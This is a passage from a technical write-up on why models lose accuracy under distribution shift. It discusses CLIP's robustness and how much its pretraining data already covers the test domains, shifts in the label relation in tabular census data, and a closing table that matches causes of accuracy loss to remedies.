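Theorem 4.1 covers a linear model with fixed inputs, whereas a deep network also learns its own features. Many networks can fit the same training data equally well, and pretraining could influence which one training finds, even for familiar kinds of input. So the theorem doesn't prove that pretraining can't reduce bias in deep networks. The evidence that it can't comes from the experiments. Fine-tuning can also distort pretrained features, as Kumar and colleagues described, and this can damage what pretraining contributed outside the task data.

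The theorem also assumes that training runs until the loss reaches its minimum. If training stops early, some of the initial weights also remain inside W. Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with the spurious tint. When they fine-tuned zero-shot CLIP with a low learning rate or for only a few passes through the data, the model kept substantial effective robustness, though its accuracy was generally lower on both the original and the shifted images. They also note that averaging a fine-tuned model with the zero-shot one can help with bias, because the zero-shot model never trained on the biased data. This may partly explain why WiSE-FT, which averages weights in this way, worked on iWildCam and FMoW.

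Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, which breaks the assumption that the loss has a minimum. Long training can then outweigh useful initial weights without changing them. If feature 1 in the two-dimensional example always matched the label, the loss would keep falling as the weight on feature 1 grew, while the weight on feature 2 stayed at 1. Once the first weight passed 5, the score for (−0.2, 1) would be negative and the pretrained model would get it wrong too.

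For real photos, the boundary of the training distribution is also unclear. No two photos are identical, so nearly every new photo is literally outside the training data. The classifier that the team used to split the test sets is a reasonable substitute for a clear boundary, but it was itself a fine-tuned CLIP model, and the team had to choose its threshold.

### Coverage of the subject in pretraining

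A model's initial weights affect its predictions on inputs unlike the task data, but whether they improve those predictions depends partly on what the pretraining data contain. CLIP may do well on sketches simply because its web images include so many of them.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest match in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions. A CLIP model trained on that collection correctly classified about 35% of test sketches with no similar image in it and up to 69% of those with a near-exact copy.

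Test images that resemble the training data might also be easier to classify, so the team also removed images and retrained CLIP. The full training set combined about 200 million LAION images with all of ImageNet. The team removed the 8.3 million images that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained only on ImageNet would typically score about 14% on the sketches at the same ImageNet accuracy, so near matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

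But the remaining data still contained millions of other drawings. A follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions such as sketches and paintings. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images and at least 6.4% of the earlier study's reduced dataset, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When the researchers trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent robustness comes from having trained on renditions, which were supposed to be new to it.

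Variety in the training data still seems to help. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), CLIP models trained on several image styles did better on a style missing from their training data than models trained mostly on natural images. So what a network learns from paintings and clip art can carry over to sketches.

Coverage also depends on the objects shown. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) relates zero-shot accuracy on a concept, such as a particular animal, to how often the concept appears in the pretraining data. The trend is roughly

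accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency),

so each equal step in accuracy takes a constant multiple of the previous amount of data. If a tenfold increase adds 5 points, for example, a gain of 20 points takes 10,000 times as many examples. Accuracy was much lower again for concepts that never appeared. This could explain why ever larger web collections do so little for rare antelopes or stained lymph nodes. It is a correlation, though, and it concerns zero-shot models, while most models in real deployments are fine-tuned.

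In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how close CLIP's features for each test image were, before fine-tuning, to its features for the correct label. This closeness, which they call *alignment*, predicted accuracy on new domains after fine-tuning much better than the test image's similarity to a pretraining image did. Having a similar image in the pretraining data is apparently of limited use unless the model has also learned what the image shows.

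They then took five standard datasets, removed the least aligned images because many had wrong labels, and divided the rest into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. One of the five is Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset. In the table, CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to the original CLIP, and the last row gives accuracy when the training data included the test domain.

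| Model | Terra Incognita, well aligned | Terra Incognita, poorly aligned | Five datasets, well aligned | Five datasets, poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 36.8 | 4.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.0 | 16.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 63.5 | 19.9 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 93.4 | 83.2 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

On average, CLIPood scored about six points below the last row on well-aligned images and almost 19 points below it on the others. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what CLIP learned in pretraining and learn few new features that carry over to new domains.

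Poor coverage can't be the whole problem for camera traps. Even on the well-aligned photos, CLIPood was 30 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on photos from the test location. Some of that gap may come from near-duplicate photos, since each location's photos were split between training and test sets. But the poorly aligned animals are clearly recognizable, because the model with local training data identified 83.2% of them correctly.

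Alignment also nearly measures whether CLIP already classifies an image correctly, so it is good at identifying difficult images but weaker at explaining why they are difficult. The team set the threshold where accuracy began to rise on these same datasets, which probably makes the contrast larger. Ramanujan and colleagues had found that pretraining on iNaturalist's wildlife images gave no more effective robustness at new cameras than pretraining on ImageNet. Coverage seems to predict a model's accuracy better than it predicts how much accuracy the model will lose.

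### When the same input needs a different answer

In all the cases so far, the correct answer is visible in the input. An outdoor cat is still recognizably a cat. Sometimes, however, the relation between input and label itself changes from place to place. The distribution of a labeled example has two factors,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

and more inputs without labels provide information only about P(x).

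In an invented example, a model predicts from census records whether people earn more than $50,000. Among people with a certain job, age and education, 70% earn more than that in California, but only 30% do in Puerto Rico. A model given only those three facts must make the same prediction in both places, so a prediction that is right for 70% of these people in California is right for only 30% in Puerto Rico. Millions more records would not reveal the difference unless they included incomes.

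Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found that changes in the relation between input and label are common in tabular data. They trained models on five datasets, mostly from the US census and traffic records, and found 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. They then estimated how much of each loss came from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in the relation between input and label. The changed relation was the main cause in at least 80% of the pairs, and the paper also reports that it caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of them.

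The table shows six of their shifts. For each one, it gives R² for the line relating accuracy before and after the shift across 22 algorithms, each run with many settings.

| Prediction and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
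| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The linear relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on shifted data is strongest for the two shifts in which mainly the inputs changed. Liu and colleagues created one of these shifts by resampling Californians by age, because they found few natural shifts of that kind. Where the relation between inputs and labels changed, a model's accuracy on the training distribution predicted its accuracy on the shifted data poorly, and the ranking of the algorithms varied from shift to shift.

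They attribute this to tables leaving out facts that matter, such as local wages and prices. One way to deal with these omissions is to collect labels in the new place, and they report that even a small validation set from there "goes a long way". The other is to add the missing facts, so that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same across places.

Pretraining on text might supply some of those facts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes using a language model to turn each row of a table into features, optionally adding background information about the place. According to the paper, this can help account for missing variables. This is consistent with the argument about unlabeled inputs, because the background information is an additional input.

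Liu and colleagues expect the relation between input and label to change less often for images, because people usually label an image by looking at it, so the image contains most of the information needed. This holds for a zebra or a tumor, but less so for household wealth in PovertyMap or for borderline conditions that doctors at two hospitals classify differently.

### Telling the causes apart

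A real shift can have several of these causes at once, and they call for different remedies. Bias and a changed relation are the easiest to confuse, because in both a cue that worked in training stops working. One check is to train a single model on labeled data from both places. If it does well in both without an input that identifies the place, the inputs contain enough information and the original training data were the problem. If it doesn't, the relation has probably changed. In the table, "tested" means that one of the experiments above supports the link, and "inferred" means that the link follows from the argument but has not been tested directly.

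| Cause of the loss | Observable sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | A classifier easily tells the new inputs from the training data. Tested on ImageNet variants, with ImageNetV2 as an exception. | Pretraining on varied data. Tested on altered photos, sketches and renditions; inferred as the reason for gains at new hospitals. |
| Bias in the task data | Errors concentrate in combinations that are rare in training, such as blond men. Tested on CelebA; inferred for hospital signatures. | Balanced or edited training data, or a retrained last layer. Tested on CelebA and, with newer labels as a possible confounder, on FMoW. |
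| Poor coverage in pretraining | The concept is rare in the pretraining data, or its images are poorly aligned with their labels. Tested as a correlation. | Pretraining data with more of the subject. Tested in reverse, by removing renditions; inferred for rare species and tissue slides. |
| Changed relation between input and label | Similar inputs have different labels in the two places, and accuracy in one poorly predicts accuracy in the other. Tested on tables; inferred for PovertyMap. | Labels from the new place, tested on tables, or the missing facts as extra inputs, inferred here from the likely cause. |
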